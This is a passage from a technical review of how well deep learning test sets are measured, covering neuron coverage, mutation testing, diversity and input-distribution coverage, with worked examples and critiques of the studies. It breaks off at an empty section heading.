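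A more informative test would use ordinary images but deliberately vary the number of errors, from perhaps 100 to 500 in each set of 1,000. The CIFAR-100 network misclassified about 2,860 test images, which would have been enough to build such sets. Even so, the low correlations matter to a tester choosing between two sets collected in the same way, because those sets will also differ only slightly in their number of errors.

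Coverage is still a poor guide to a test set's effectiveness when we count faults instead of wrong predictions. Aghababaeyan and colleagues treated each group of similar errors as one fault. Across 210 combinations of network, coverage measure and set size, they rarely found a significant positive correlation between coverage and the number of faults found.

For ordinary software, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues preferred to compare tests chosen for coverage with the same number chosen at random, to see which find more errors. This comparison doesn't favour neuron coverage either. In Weiss and Tonella's study of prioritisation, ordering tests by neuron coverage mostly did no better than random order.

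### Coverage and robustness

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined whether networks tested with higher coverage resist attacks better. They trained 14 networks on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, then retrained each one three times, adding adversarial examples from a different attack each time, for a total of 100 networks.

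Dong and colleagues measured robustness in two ways. The CLEVER score estimates how much an attacker must change an input before the prediction can change, so a higher score means a more robust network. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, so a lower value is better. They then calculated the coverage of the original test images on each network and its correlation with both measures.

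NC had weak negative correlations with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between a coverage measure and robustness was a weak one between SNAC and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

These results are little help in judging whether one test set is better than another, because every network for a dataset had the same test set. They show only that networks in which the images activated more neurons were not more robust. A network's design may affect its coverage as much as the tests do, since the three digit classifiers in the DeepXplore experiments had very different NC on the same MNIST images.

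The second part of the study more closely resembles how a developer would use coverage. Dong and colleagues calculated how much the adversarial examples increased each test set's coverage and how much the network's robustness changed after retraining. Larger increases in coverage were not associated with larger gains in robustness for any measure. For top-k neuron coverage on CIFAR-10, the correlation with the change in CLEVER score was negative.

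The test sets here varied in size because they included only successful adversarial examples, and the attacks' success rates ranged from 25% to 94%. This would have made a positive correlation hard to interpret, but there was none. Dong and colleagues point out that a programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can correct the faulty line, whereas retraining can produce a network that behaves quite differently from the old one.

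### Raising coverage on purpose

Correlations can't show what happens when a tester tries to increase coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this by modifying existing attacks to reward activating a more diverse set of neurons as well as causing an error. They then checked the resulting images for errors, naturalness and bias towards particular classes.

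Higher NC generally made the test sets worse, because they exposed fewer errors, their images looked less natural, and the network's predictions were concentrated in fewer classes. That concentration is a problem because, if a digit classifier reads most of the generated images as 8, a tester will learn little about mistakes other than misreading digits as 8.

Part of the loss may come from giving the attack two goals, since an attack that has to cause errors and activate new neurons will probably cause fewer errors than one that only has to cause errors. DeepXplore also found fewer disagreements with its coverage term switched on. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using NC to generate tests, but weaker evidence about two existing test sets that differ in NC.

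Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided generation with gradient-based attacks, which change an image's pixels in the direction that increases the network's error fastest. The attacks were better at finding errors, and retraining on their images made the network more robust than retraining on the coverage-guided images. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the work with a larger network and higher-resolution images and reached the same conclusion.

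The coverage-guided tools found some errors that retraining on gradient-based examples failed to correct. Yan and colleagues thought this was because the tools could alter images in ways that gradient-based attacks can't. But the replication restricted the tools to alterations that both methods could make, and the errors remained after retraining. Coverage-guided generation may therefore be a useful addition to gradient-based attacks. However, the tools also have their own way of altering and selecting images, so the coverage signal may not be why they find different errors.

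*DeepHunter* reports a more favourable result. The study used three versions of each network, with version B known to be better than version A, and generated tests using version C. B was mostly more accurate than A on these tests, as it should have been. The starting images could not show this difference because all three versions classified them all correctly. But randomly altered images might also have shown it, so this result alone doesn't show that coverage made the tests better.

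### Why the studies disagree

Differences in test set size explain some of the early favourable results, including those in which researchers added adversarial examples to an existing test set and coverage rose. But size can't explain LSC's high correlations in Chen and colleagues' mixed sets, which all had the same number of inputs. The type of input matters more in those sets, since the correlations nearly disappear when sets contain only ordinary inputs.

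Neither control explains why results differ so much between networks. With Carlini-Wagner examples and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per set, LSC had a correlation of 0.68 on ResNet-20 and 0.04 on VGG-16. A tester with a new network can't know which of these it will resemble without collecting labelled errors, and coverage was attractive partly because it didn't require them.

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also found that many neuron-based measures poorly reflect a test set's ability to detect defects. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that better measures would not solve the problem. High coverage implies that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training, but the test set may share the training set's biases. If neither set contains 7s with a crossbar, for instance, the tests could activate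 every neuron without revealing that a postal scanner misreads them.

This argument is strongest against NC and KMNC. A test set can score high on NBC or SNAC only if it produces neuron outputs outside the training range, so it must differ from the training data in some way. But that difference may not be the one that matters to the scanner's users.

### Choosing neurons by importance or cause

Some researchers responded by trying to make coverage reflect how a network reaches its decisions. According to *NPC* (2022), coarse earlier measures can miss important behaviour because activating another neuron may not involve any new decision, while very fine ones need a huge number of inputs. The paper's measure, neuron path coverage (NPC), instead tries to represent the network's decision structure, much as paths through a program represent the choices it makes.

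Importance-driven coverage, which Gerasimou and colleagues proposed in 2020, counts only the neurons that contribute most to the network's predictions. The calculation has three steps:

1. Trace the network's predictions back through its layers to estimate how much each neuron contributed, and select the most important ones in a layer.
2. Divide each selected neuron's training outputs into clusters of similar values.
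3. Calculate the share of all possible combinations of clusters that the test inputs reach.

If two neurons have two clusters each and a third has three, there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. A test set that produces three of them scores 25%. This measure avoids the arbitrary threshold of NC and accounts for neurons acting together. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Six neurons with three clusters each have 729 combinations, so 100 inputs can't score above about 14%. Some combinations may also be impossible for any realistic image to produce.

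*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes LidSA, a related version of surprise that also uses only important neurons. LidSA estimates how many dimensions the activation traces effectively occupy around an input. Causality-aware coverage, from 2023, uses statistical tests of independence to identify causal relationships between neurons. This addresses the objection that NC treats neurons as unrelated, but a measure can describe a network's internal workings accurately and still fail to predict its errors.

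### Measuring the spread of a layer

Yuan and colleagues proposed neural coverage (NLC) in 2023. They objected that thresholds and sections discard information about a neuron's exact output. NLC instead measures how widely the test inputs spread out a layer's activation traces. For a single neuron, it is the variance of the outputs. For a layer with m neurons:

NLC(layer) = (sum of the absolute values in the layer's covariance matrix) ÷ m²

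Suppose a layer has three neurons, each with a variance of 4, and the second neuron has a covariance of 1 with each of the others, which have a covariance of 0 with each other. The covariance matrix lists each covariance twice, so its nine values add up to 12 + 4 = 16, and the layer's NLC is 16 ÷ 9, or about 1.78. The network's score is the sum of its layers' NLC values.

Yuan and colleagues drew up eight requirements for a coverage measure. For example, it should use continuous outputs, account for correlations between neurons, be quick to update and have no settings for the tester to choose. By their analysis, only NLC meets all eight.

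Kim and colleagues argue that the variance-based measure isn't a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower the score. Two inputs that give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the original two inputs are still in the test set. Readers can check this arithmetic themselves, which matters because two members of the team, Kim and Yoo, also helped create surprise coverage, a rival measure.

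Yuan and colleagues ignore new inputs that would lower the score, so the result depends on the order of the tests. For example, a tester who starts with 10 and −10 gets 100 and then ignores 5 and −5. A tester who starts with 5 and −5 gets 25, then 62.5 after adding 10 and −10.

Kim and colleagues measured this effect by calculating NLC for the same images in 20 random orders, using three networks for each of two datasets. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below on ImageNet. A small difference between two test sets could therefore come from the order of the images. Calculating the variance from the whole set at once would avoid this, but the score could fall again when the tester added inputs. That is a serious drawback for a developer tracking progress, but not for someone comparing two finished sets of equal size.

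NLC also has no upper limit, so a developer can't tell how much testing remains. A network's total score may mostly reflect a single layer. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the last layer always contributed more than 89% of the total. Covariances grow with the square of the outputs, so a layer whose outputs are ten times as large can contribute 100 times as much. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting each layer separately, but one test set may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

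Adding up the covariances also loses information about which neurons vary together. In the three-neuron example, NLC would still be 1.78 if the first and third neurons had a covariance of 2 and the second varied independently. Kim and colleagues propose using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the traces occupy. The determinant is 56 for the original example and 48 for this variation. But it is zero if any neuron gives the same output for every test input, however much the others vary, so a practical version would have to handle such neurons.

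### What NLC's evidence shows

Yuan and colleagues tested NLC by constructing test sets and deciding in advance which should score higher. They expected sets of successful adversarial examples to score higher than the 10,000 ordinary test images. They also altered 1,000 images with an attack but kept only alterations that left the predictions unchanged, and expected this set to score lower than the ordinary one. Only NLC ranked the sets as expected in both comparisons.

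Kim and colleagues dispute the second expectation. They argue that even if altering an image doesn't change the prediction, it may move the image closer to the boundary between two classes, where a later version of the network could get it wrong. To test this, they used 101 deliberately modified versions of a CIFAR-10 model. The ordinary images exposed 44 of them and the altered images exposed 46. A difference of two is too small to show that the altered images are better tests, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that they must be worse.

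They also object to the assumption that a test set which reveals more faults should always have higher coverage. In ordinary software, a single failing test usually covers less code than a large set of passing tests. Likewise, a set of only unusual cases may find many errors while leaving most ordinary cases untested. This is a fair criticism of the expectation that adversarial examples should raise coverage, but it also means that a tester can't treat coverage as a substitute for the ability to find faults without separate evidence that the two are correlated.

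Kim and colleagues recommend that future studies build a series of test sets, each containing the previous one, and measure how much coverage changes. Each set is at least as strong as the one before, so the correct order is known. But the sets also grow, which brings back the problem of size. A fairer comparison would include a second series that grows by the same number of randomly chosen inputs.

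They also recommend testing coverage against a wider range of faults, including mistakes developers make when writing or configuring a network. They suggest planting artificial faults because there is no comprehensive collection of real ones yet.

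## Can deliberately altered models reveal a weak test set?

In mutation testing, a tester plants faults in copies of a network and scores a test set by how many of the altered copies it distinguishes from the original. Scores can drop sharply for test sets that researchers have deliberately weakened, but the version whose scores respond most clearly to this weakening requires thousands of training runs, and its planted faults only loosely resemble real ones.

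The method comes from testing ordinary software. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. A test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

In the ticket program, one mutant might replace "under twelve" with "twelve or under". The tests with an eight-year-old and a thirty-year-old cover every branch but don't kill this mutant, because both versions charge the same fare at each of those ages. The tester can see from the surviving mutant that a test with a twelve-year-old is missing.

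Real faults are often more complicated than one changed symbol. Mutation testing therefore relies on the coupling effect, the assumption that tests that detect simple faults will also detect complex ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites studies of Java projects and of software at Google that support this assumption, and examines whether it also holds for neural networks.

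### Altering a network before or after training

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted the method to neural networks in two ways. The first alters the training data or the training program and then trains a new network. The second alters the weights, neurons or layers of an already trained network, which is much faster. The tool DeepMutation++ (2019) uses only the second approach. It has eight kinds of alteration for ordinary networks and nine for recurrent networks, which process sequences such as speech.

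Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, returned to the first approach because they wanted mutants based on mistakes developers really make. They went through three collections of real faults from programming forums, code repositories and interviews, and left out those that crash the program, since any test would reveal them. This gave them 35 kinds of alteration, and their tool implements 24 of them.

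| Altered part | When | Typical alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Before training | Change some labels, remove images, add noise |
| Training program | Before training | Remove a layer, train for fewer epochs, change the formula for error that training tries to reduce (the loss function) |
| Weights | After training | Add random noise, shuffle the weights leading into a neuron |
| Neurons | After training | Set a neuron's output to zero, reverse its sign, swap two neurons |
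| Layers | After training | Remove, add or duplicate a layer |

### Counting the mutants that a test set kills

Ma and colleagues first discard every test image that the original network gets wrong. Any remaining image kills a mutant if the mutant misclassifies it. The plain score is:

mutation score = killed mutants ÷ all mutants

One image is enough to kill a mutant, so a large test set can easily kill them all. Ma and colleagues therefore count each class separately:

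class-by-class score = killed pairs of a mutant and a class ÷ (mutants × classes)

For example, a test set kills the pair of mutant 3 and digit 7 if it contains at least one 7 that the original network classifies correctly and mutant 3 misclassifies. Ten mutants and ten digits make 100 pairs, so a test set that kills 63 scores 63%. Its plain score could still be 100% if every mutant misclassifies at least one digit. ADEPT, the tool by Kao and colleagues, makes mutants in both ways but reports the plain score.

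Discarding the images that the network gets wrong requires labels, so a tester can't use this score to reject a weak test set before paying for them, as they could with coverage or surprise. It also means that images that expose the network's current errors don't affect the score. The score indicates whether the tests would detect a change in how the network was built, not how many of its current errors they find.

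To test the class-by-class score, Ma and colleagues compared balanced sets of images with sets of the same size in which about 80% of the images came from one class. They used two digit classifiers and one CIFAR-10 classifier, and the balanced sets scored higher in every comparison. This result nearly follows from the formula, because a lopsided set of 1,000 images has only about 22 from each of the other nine classes and so has fewer chances to kill the pairs that involve those classes.

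The mutants also had higher error rates on the balanced sets in all 12 comparisons. This is harder to explain, because favouring a randomly chosen class should not change the error rate on average. Each comparison used only five draws, so the favoured classes may have happened to be easy.

The mutation score is more useful for showing where a test set is weak. Each digit can contribute at most 10 percentage points to the total. For one digit classifier, the 8s in the MNIST test set contributed 9.72 points and the 3s only 6.25, so Ma and colleagues suggest improving the tests for 3s first. But the network may just be harder to disrupt on 3s, in which case new images of 3s would add little. *DeepMetis* (2021) automatically adds test inputs to raise the score.

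### Separating a fault from chance

Running the same training program twice may produce two networks that each misclassify about 100 of 10,000 images, but rarely the same 100. If one misclassified image is enough to kill a mutant, a second run of the unaltered program would count as a killed mutant.

Ma and colleagues fixed the random numbers used in training so that the same program and data would always give the same network. But any change to the data also changes the course of training, so a single run can't show whether a mutant's errors come from the planted fault or from chance. Altering a trained network avoids this difficulty, although the result still depends on which weights the tool happens to pick.

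Jahangirova and Tonella proposed in 2020 that killing should be a statistical judgement. DeepCrime applies their rule as follows:

1. Train the original network 20 times and the mutant 20 times.
2. Measure the accuracy of all 40 networks on the test set.
3. Count the mutant as killed if the difference in accuracy is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and Cohen's d is at least 0.5.

Cohen's d is the difference between the two mean accuracies divided by the standard deviation between runs. Suppose the original network averages 99.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. A mutant that averages 98.9% with the same standard deviation has a d of 1, and the test set kills it. One that averages 98.97% has a d of 0.3 and survives. With 20 runs of each, a difference is generally significant only if d is at least about 0.64, so the condition on d affects the result only if the tester trains more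 than 20 of each.

This rule uses the average accuracy over the whole test set, so adding inputs can lower the score, whereas adding inputs can never lower neuron coverage. For example, a set of 100 crossed 7s may kill a mutant that misreads only crossed 7s, but adding thousands of easy digits could make the difference in accuracy too small to detect.

DeepCrime uses the training data as the standard for which mutants a good test set should kill, because Humbatova and colleagues expect the network to be most sensitive to the inputs it learned from. For each kind of alteration, the score is the share of settings killed by the training data that the test set also kills. For example, when the alteration is to remove training images, the setting is the percentage removed. If the training data kill every mutant with between 5% and 99% of its images removed, and the test set kills only those with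 at least 25% removed, the score is (99 − 25) ÷ (99 − 5), or 79%. The overall score is the average over all kinds of alteration.

The earlier results from Ma and colleagues cast doubt on this standard. When they altered the data or program for their CIFAR-10 classifier, the mutants misclassified 17.2% of the balanced test images but only 3.84% of the balanced training images, although the original had classified all of them correctly. A retrained mutant has learned most of the training images again, so it may still classify them correctly while doing worse on new ones. DeepCrime's score does not count faults that a test set detects but the training data do not.

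### Weak and strong test sets

Humbatova and colleagues tested whether mutation scores fall when a test set gets worse. For each of four systems, they compared the original test set with a weaker subset of it. For MNIST, the weaker subset contained only images that the network classified with a confidence of 1.

| System | Inputs, weak / strong | DeepMutation++, weak / strong | DeepCrime, weak / strong |
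|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 4,813 / 10,000 | 5.1% / 5.9% | 11.9% / 100% |
| Speaker recognition | 686 / 1,350 | 6.2% / 8.5% | 46.8% / 85.0% |
| Steering | 1,000 / 2,432 | 19.1% / 19.8% | 0% / 77.0% |
| Direction of gaze | 4,000 / 25,857 | 27.7% / 33.4% | 62.2% / 92.5% |

DeepCrime separated the sets much more clearly on all four systems. Humbatova and colleagues suggest this is because its alterations are based on real faults and take effect during training.

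But the scoring rules also differ. The DeepMutation++ score is the share of mutants that each input kills, averaged over the inputs. This is close to an average error rate, so removing a few hundred decisive images from a large set of easy ones barely changes it. DeepCrime instead counts each mutant as either killed or not, so a small change in accuracy can change the result. A fair comparison of the mutants would have used one scoring rule for both tools.

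The weak sets were also easy to recognise. A tester could have identified the weak MNIST set in seconds by checking the network's confidence. KMNC and surprise adequacy also gave the weak sets lower scores, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer mutation scores to these measures, which need less computation. A harder experiment would compare test sets of equal size that expose different numbers of faults but on which the network is similarly confident.

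*TEASMA* examines the link between mutation score and fault detection more directly, using alterations from both DeepCrime and DeepMutation++. Because this relationship varies between networks, a developer would have to establish it for their own network before using a mutation score of, say, 70% to estimate how many faults the tests would find.

### Alterations that are too easy or impossible to detect

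A mutant that nearly every input exposes can't distinguish a strong test set from a weak one. Humbatova and colleagues call a mutant trivial if, on average, at least 90% of the training inputs expose it. They found only 13 trivial mutants across five systems, and 12 of these had a changed loss function.

Redundant mutants were more common. A mutant is redundant if any input that kills some other mutant also tends to kill it. For example, a test set that detects the loss of 20% of the training data will almost certainly detect the loss of 99%. Of the 280 mutants that the training data killed, 113 were redundant. Counting them separately would raise a test set's score without showing that it can detect more kinds of fault.

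At the other extreme, some alterations make no detectable difference. DeepCrime tried 670 settings in total, and the training data failed to kill 390 of them. Many of these failures were deliberate, because the tool searches for the mildest alteration that it can still detect. But the training data did not detect the removal of the validation set (the data developers use to monitor training) in any of the five systems. Such a mutant may be as good as the original, in which case its survival is not evidence about the quality of the tests.

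Detection can also fail when accuracy is already at its maximum. Ahmed and colleagues found that, for one of the real faults they examined, both the faulty network and the corrected one were 100% accurate on the test data. They recommend checking for this before making any mutants, and using other signs of a fault as well as accuracy, such as changes in confidence or in the results for each class.

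### How closely mutants resemble real faults

Ahmed and colleagues collected 86 real faults for which they could run both the faulty and the corrected version. They used DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ to make mutants of each corrected version, and trained every network five times. They then compared the inputs that exposed each mutant with those that exposed the real fault.

They used two measures. Coupling strength is the number of inputs that expose both the mutant and the real fault, divided by the number that expose the mutant. Behavioural similarity divides the same count by the number of inputs that expose at least one of the two. If four inputs expose a mutant, six expose the real fault and three expose both, coupling strength is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 and similarity is 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.43. The full formulas also weight each input by how often it exposes the fault over the five runs.

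Mutants made before training resembled real faults more closely on both measures, with the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64. Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in favor of these mutants, but statistical tests that don't depend on this choice gave the same result.

The mutants still resembled real faults only weakly. For most kinds of alteration made before training, median coupling strength was above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. Median similarity was only about 0.15 to 0.25, so most inputs that exposed either a typical mutant or the real fault did not expose both. For alterations made after training, coupling strength reached about 0.5 and similarity stayed below 0.2. Faults in the training data, such as missing values and duplicates, were especially hard to imitate.

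Coupling strength can also be high when a mutant and a real fault have different causes. If the fault makes a network misclassify everything, every input that exposes any mutant also exposes the fault, so coupling strength is 1. Removing the validation set was among the three alterations with the highest coupling strength, even though Humbatova and colleagues had been unable to detect this alteration in any system. Some of the coupling may come from difficult inputs that almost any retrained network is liable to get wrong. Comparing the real faults with unaltered networks that had been retrained would show how much.

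The gap between mutants and real faults may arise partly because DeepCrime makes only one kind of change per mutant. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out that a real fault may combine several problems, such as a wrong activation function and a wrong loss function. Applying DeepCrime repeatedly could reproduce some of these combinations, but it would also multiply the number of possible mutants.

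### The cost of training the mutants

Humbatova and colleagues had to retrain networks 13,400 times for their experiments on five systems. At ten minutes each, that would take one computer 93 days. Such experiments also need a lot of storage. The first of two parts of *DeepCrime mutations for MNIST* (2021) takes up 38.9 GB for a single small digit classifier.

Ahmed and colleagues cite TEASMA's finding that altering a trained network is about 150 times faster than altering the data or program and retraining. They also describe MuFF, a newer tool that weakens weights or neurons in a trained network and checks that its mutants give stable results. MuFF generates mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime and is only slightly less sensitive to changes in test-set quality, but nobody has yet compared its mutants with the 86 real faults.

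Running fewer mutants also saves time. *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025) does this by grouping similar ones. For teams that lack the computing power for many training runs, Ahmed and colleagues suggest making a few mutants before training, using the most realistic kinds of alteration, and adding others with altered weights and neurons, which take less computation. They advise against relying on this second kind alone.

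## Can adequacy be measured by diversity, input features or decision boundaries?

The variety of the images in a test set seems to predict the number of faults it exposes better than neuron or surprise coverage does, although the link is weak. Less evidence supports measures based on input features or decision boundaries. All three should take much less computation than mutation scores from DeepCrime, because none of them requires retraining the network under test.

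### How much space the images span

Geometric diversity measures how much the images in a test set differ from one another. To calculate it, Aghababaeyan and colleagues run each image through VGG-16, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and record the values from a late layer as the image's features. They used features from the same network to group wrong predictions into faults. If each row of a matrix V holds one image's features, the diversity of a test set S is:

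G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ)

The determinant (det) is the square of the volume that the feature vectors span. For two images, this volume is the area of a parallelogram. Two vectors of length 1 at a right angle form a square with an area of 1, so the set scores 1. If they are 10 degrees apart, the parallelogram is thin and the score is sin²(10°), or about 0.03. Two identical images span no area and score 0.

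A single duplicate reduces a set's score to 0, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. The score is also 0 for any set with more images than features. The layer used to group faults has 512 features, so scoring a set of 1,000 images requires features from a larger layer.

Adding an image to a test set can lower its geometric diversity score. Suppose two images score 1, and a third image's vector has a length of 1 but extends only 0.5 outside the plane of the first two vectors. The score falls to 0.5², or 0.25, even though the larger set exposes at least as many faults. Geometric diversity is therefore suitable only for comparing sets of equal size.

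Aghababaeyan and colleagues rescale each feature so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If a tester rescaled every set separately, a set of two nearly identical images with values of 0.50 and 0.51 would end up with 0 and 1, and the images would look completely different. Taking the lowest and highest values from the whole pool of images avoids this.

To check that the score responds to variety, the researchers started with 20 sets of 100 images, each from a single class, and replaced some of the images with ones from other classes. Geometric diversity rose with every class they added. They also tried two other measures:

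- The standard deviation measure combines the standard deviations of all the features. It mostly rose as well, with a few dips.
- Normalised compression distance is based on how much a set shrinks when a program compresses it. It stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913 however many classes the set contained, and took about an hour per set, so the researchers dropped it.

Standard deviation can be higher for a test set with two separate clumps than for a more varied one. Four images with values of 0, 0, 1 and 1 for some feature have a standard deviation of 0.5. Four images spaced evenly from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of only 0.37, although all of them differ. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) proposes a newer measure based on how widely a test set's classes spread out in a network's latent space (the space of its internal representations). Any measure of distance from a centre could have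 the same weakness.

### Diversity and the number of faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether more diverse test sets expose more faults in six trained networks. For each network, they drew 60 random sets of ordinary images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000. A set counted as exposing a fault if it included at least one misclassified image from that fault's group. They correlated the number of faults exposed with diversity and with seven coverage measures. The table shows how many of the 30 combinations of network and set size gave a significant positive correlation.

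| Measure | Significant positive correlations |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| Standard deviation | 10 of 30 |
| KMNC | 5 of 30 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 of 30 |
| LSC | 3 of 30 |
| NC, NBC and SNAC | 2 of 30 each |
| DSC | 0 of 30 |

A measure unrelated to faults would produce about one such result by chance. Geometric diversity clearly did better than both surprise coverage measures, though the researchers did not try the average surprise of each set.

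The correlations for geometric diversity were consistent but weak, between 0.25 and 0.39 for four of the networks. With a correlation of 0.31, a tester who picked the more diverse of two random sets would get the one with more faults about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The 20 correlations for these four networks also vary less than they should. With only 60 sets per calculation, chance alone should give correlations of this size a standard deviation of about 0.12, but theirs is less than 0.04. The researchers may have reused some images across networks or set sizes, which could explain part of this, but the experiment is worth repeating with fresh samples.

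In the smallest sets, counting faults is similar to counting errors. One of the CIFAR-10 networks gets about 17 of 100 images wrong, and its errors form 187 groups. If the groups were equally large, the 17 errors would come from about 16 groups. Yet Aghababaeyan and colleagues mention that, in preliminary experiments, diversity had no significant correlation with the share of wrong predictions. Both findings can be true if a few groups contain most of the errors. The difference between faults and errors matters more for sets of 1,000 images, where many errors must share a group.

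A more serious concern is that the diversity scores and the fault groups both come from VGG-16 features. A set whose images are spread widely in this feature space is more likely to include images from many groups, whether or not the groups correspond to real faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this effect by grouping all the test images, including those the network classified correctly. For two networks and four set sizes, they found no significant positive correlation between the number of these groups in a set and the number of faults.

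This makes the concern less likely to explain the whole result. But the check used the number of groups in a set, not its diversity score, and both kinds of group came from the same features. Grouping the errors with features from a different network would be a more direct test. The grouping also depends on its settings, which the researchers chose after trying more than 500 combinations for each network.

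### A score that ignores the network

Geometric diversity requires only the images and a pretrained network to extract their features. A tester can calculate it without labels, training data or access to the network under test, which helps when another company owns that network. It also took a fifth to a third as long to compute as LSC or DSC.

The drawback of measuring diversity is that a test set gets the same score whichever network it is for, so the score can't be used to target a particular network's weaknesses. Suppose one digit classifier misreads crossed 7s and another misreads slanted 4s. The most diverse set of 100 digits is the same for both, although each would benefit from different tests.

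*DeepGD* (2023) addresses this by combining geometric diversity with the network's uncertainty about each image. It uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate sets of a fixed size, mixes and alters them, and keeps those that no other set beats on both scores. The uncertainty score favours images that the network is likely to get wrong, and the diversity score makes the search less likely to choose 100 images that reveal the same mistake. Measuring uncertainty requires running the network on the whole pool of images, so DeepGD loses part of the advantage of using diversity alone.

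The evidence for geometric diversity comes only from image classifiers. VGG-16 takes only images as input, so a tester would need another source of features for audio or text. VGG-16 was also trained on photographs of objects, so its features for two medical scans may be nearly identical even when a doctor would see an important difference between them.

### Generated inputs that fall outside the task

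Adding a photograph of a shoe to a test set of handwritten digits makes the set more diverse but doesn't make it a better test. A high score means little if it comes from inputs that the network was never meant to handle. This validity problem is serious when a program generates the test images, but minor when people have collected them for the task.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reviewed test generation tools, including the fuzzers DLFuzz and TensorFuzz, and reported that none of them checks whether its generated inputs follow the distribution of the training data. Some tools limit how they may alter an image, but even a small black rectangle added by DeepXplore can cover the strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 3, leaving the image with no correct label.

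Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, cite an earlier study in which out-of-distribution inputs inflated neuron coverage and its refinements. This is expected for SNAC because an image unlike the training data is more likely to push neurons above their training maximum. A generator guided by SNAC may therefore be rewarded for producing images that are invalid for the task. Like adversarial examples, invalid images can also raise both coverage and the number of "wrong" predictions, which makes coverage look like a better predictor of errors than it is.

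### Coverage of learned features

Input distribution coverage (IDC) is meant to count only realistic inputs and to measure how many combinations of features they contain. A good test set of handwritten digits, for example, would combine features such as slant, thickness and size in many ways. For most tasks nobody has a list of such features, so Dola and colleagues train a second network to learn them from the training data.

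This network is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and its decoder reconstructs an approximation of the image from that vector. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number. Training improves the reconstruction and also pushes the latent vectors of all the images towards a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. IDC needs this known distribution to divide up the latent space sensibly.

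Dola and colleagues illustrate the idea with dSprites, a collection of simple black-and-white shapes. Each image has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, but the VAE describes it with six numbers. Five of these each change one property of the shape (its horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation or form), and the sixth has no visible effect.

IDC then scores a test set as follows:

1. Discard the test inputs that an out-of-distribution detector rejects.
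2. Encode each remaining input as a latent vector, and discard any that lies in a very unlikely part of the latent space.
3. Ignore the dimensions that carry no information, such as the sixth number for dSprites.
4. Divide each remaining dimension into intervals, and record which interval the input falls into.
5. Count the combinations of intervals that the tests contain, and divide by the number of combinations that realistic inputs could produce.

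The detector in the first step uses a score called likelihood regret. It calculates how probable the input is according to a VAE, then trains the encoder a little further on that single input. The score is how much the probability rises. It rises little for a familiar digit, because the encoder already handles it well, but a lot for a shoe, so the detector rejects the shoe.

The second step relies on the fact that most of the probability in a normal distribution with many dimensions lies in a shell around the centre. With ten dimensions, for example, 95% of it lies between about 1.8 and 4.5 units from the centre. The tester chooses how much of the distribution to include. Dola and colleagues suggest 95% for an ordinary system and 99.999% for a critical one. The higher percentage makes the shell thicker and full coverage harder to reach.

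### Counting pairs instead of every combination

Testing every combination of features quickly becomes impossible. Ten features with five intervals each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Dola and colleagues therefore count only combinations of a few features at a time, as DeepCT does with neurons. If the tester chooses pairs, the same ten features form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total.

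Suppose a digit has three features, each coded 0 or 1: thin or thick, upright or slanted, and plain or crossed. Each of the three pairs of features has four combinations of values, making 12 in total. The tests (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) include every value of every feature, but they cover only the 6 combinations in which both values match, so coverage is 50%.

Four tests are enough to cover all 12 combinations: (0,0,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0). But they don't include a thick, slanted, crossed 7. If the network fails only when all three features occur together, a test set that covers every pair can miss the fault. Covering every combination of three features would require that test, but also more inputs.

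Byun and Rayadurgam had already proposed counting combinations in the latent space of a VAE. Their version did not exclude invalid inputs, and it counted every full combination. Dola and colleagues estimate that there are around 10⁸¹ of these for some datasets. Later results for a related measure, manifold combination coverage, were not encouraging either. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that it was about as good at revealing errors as measures based on neurons, and no better for retraining.

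### Evidence for input distribution coverage

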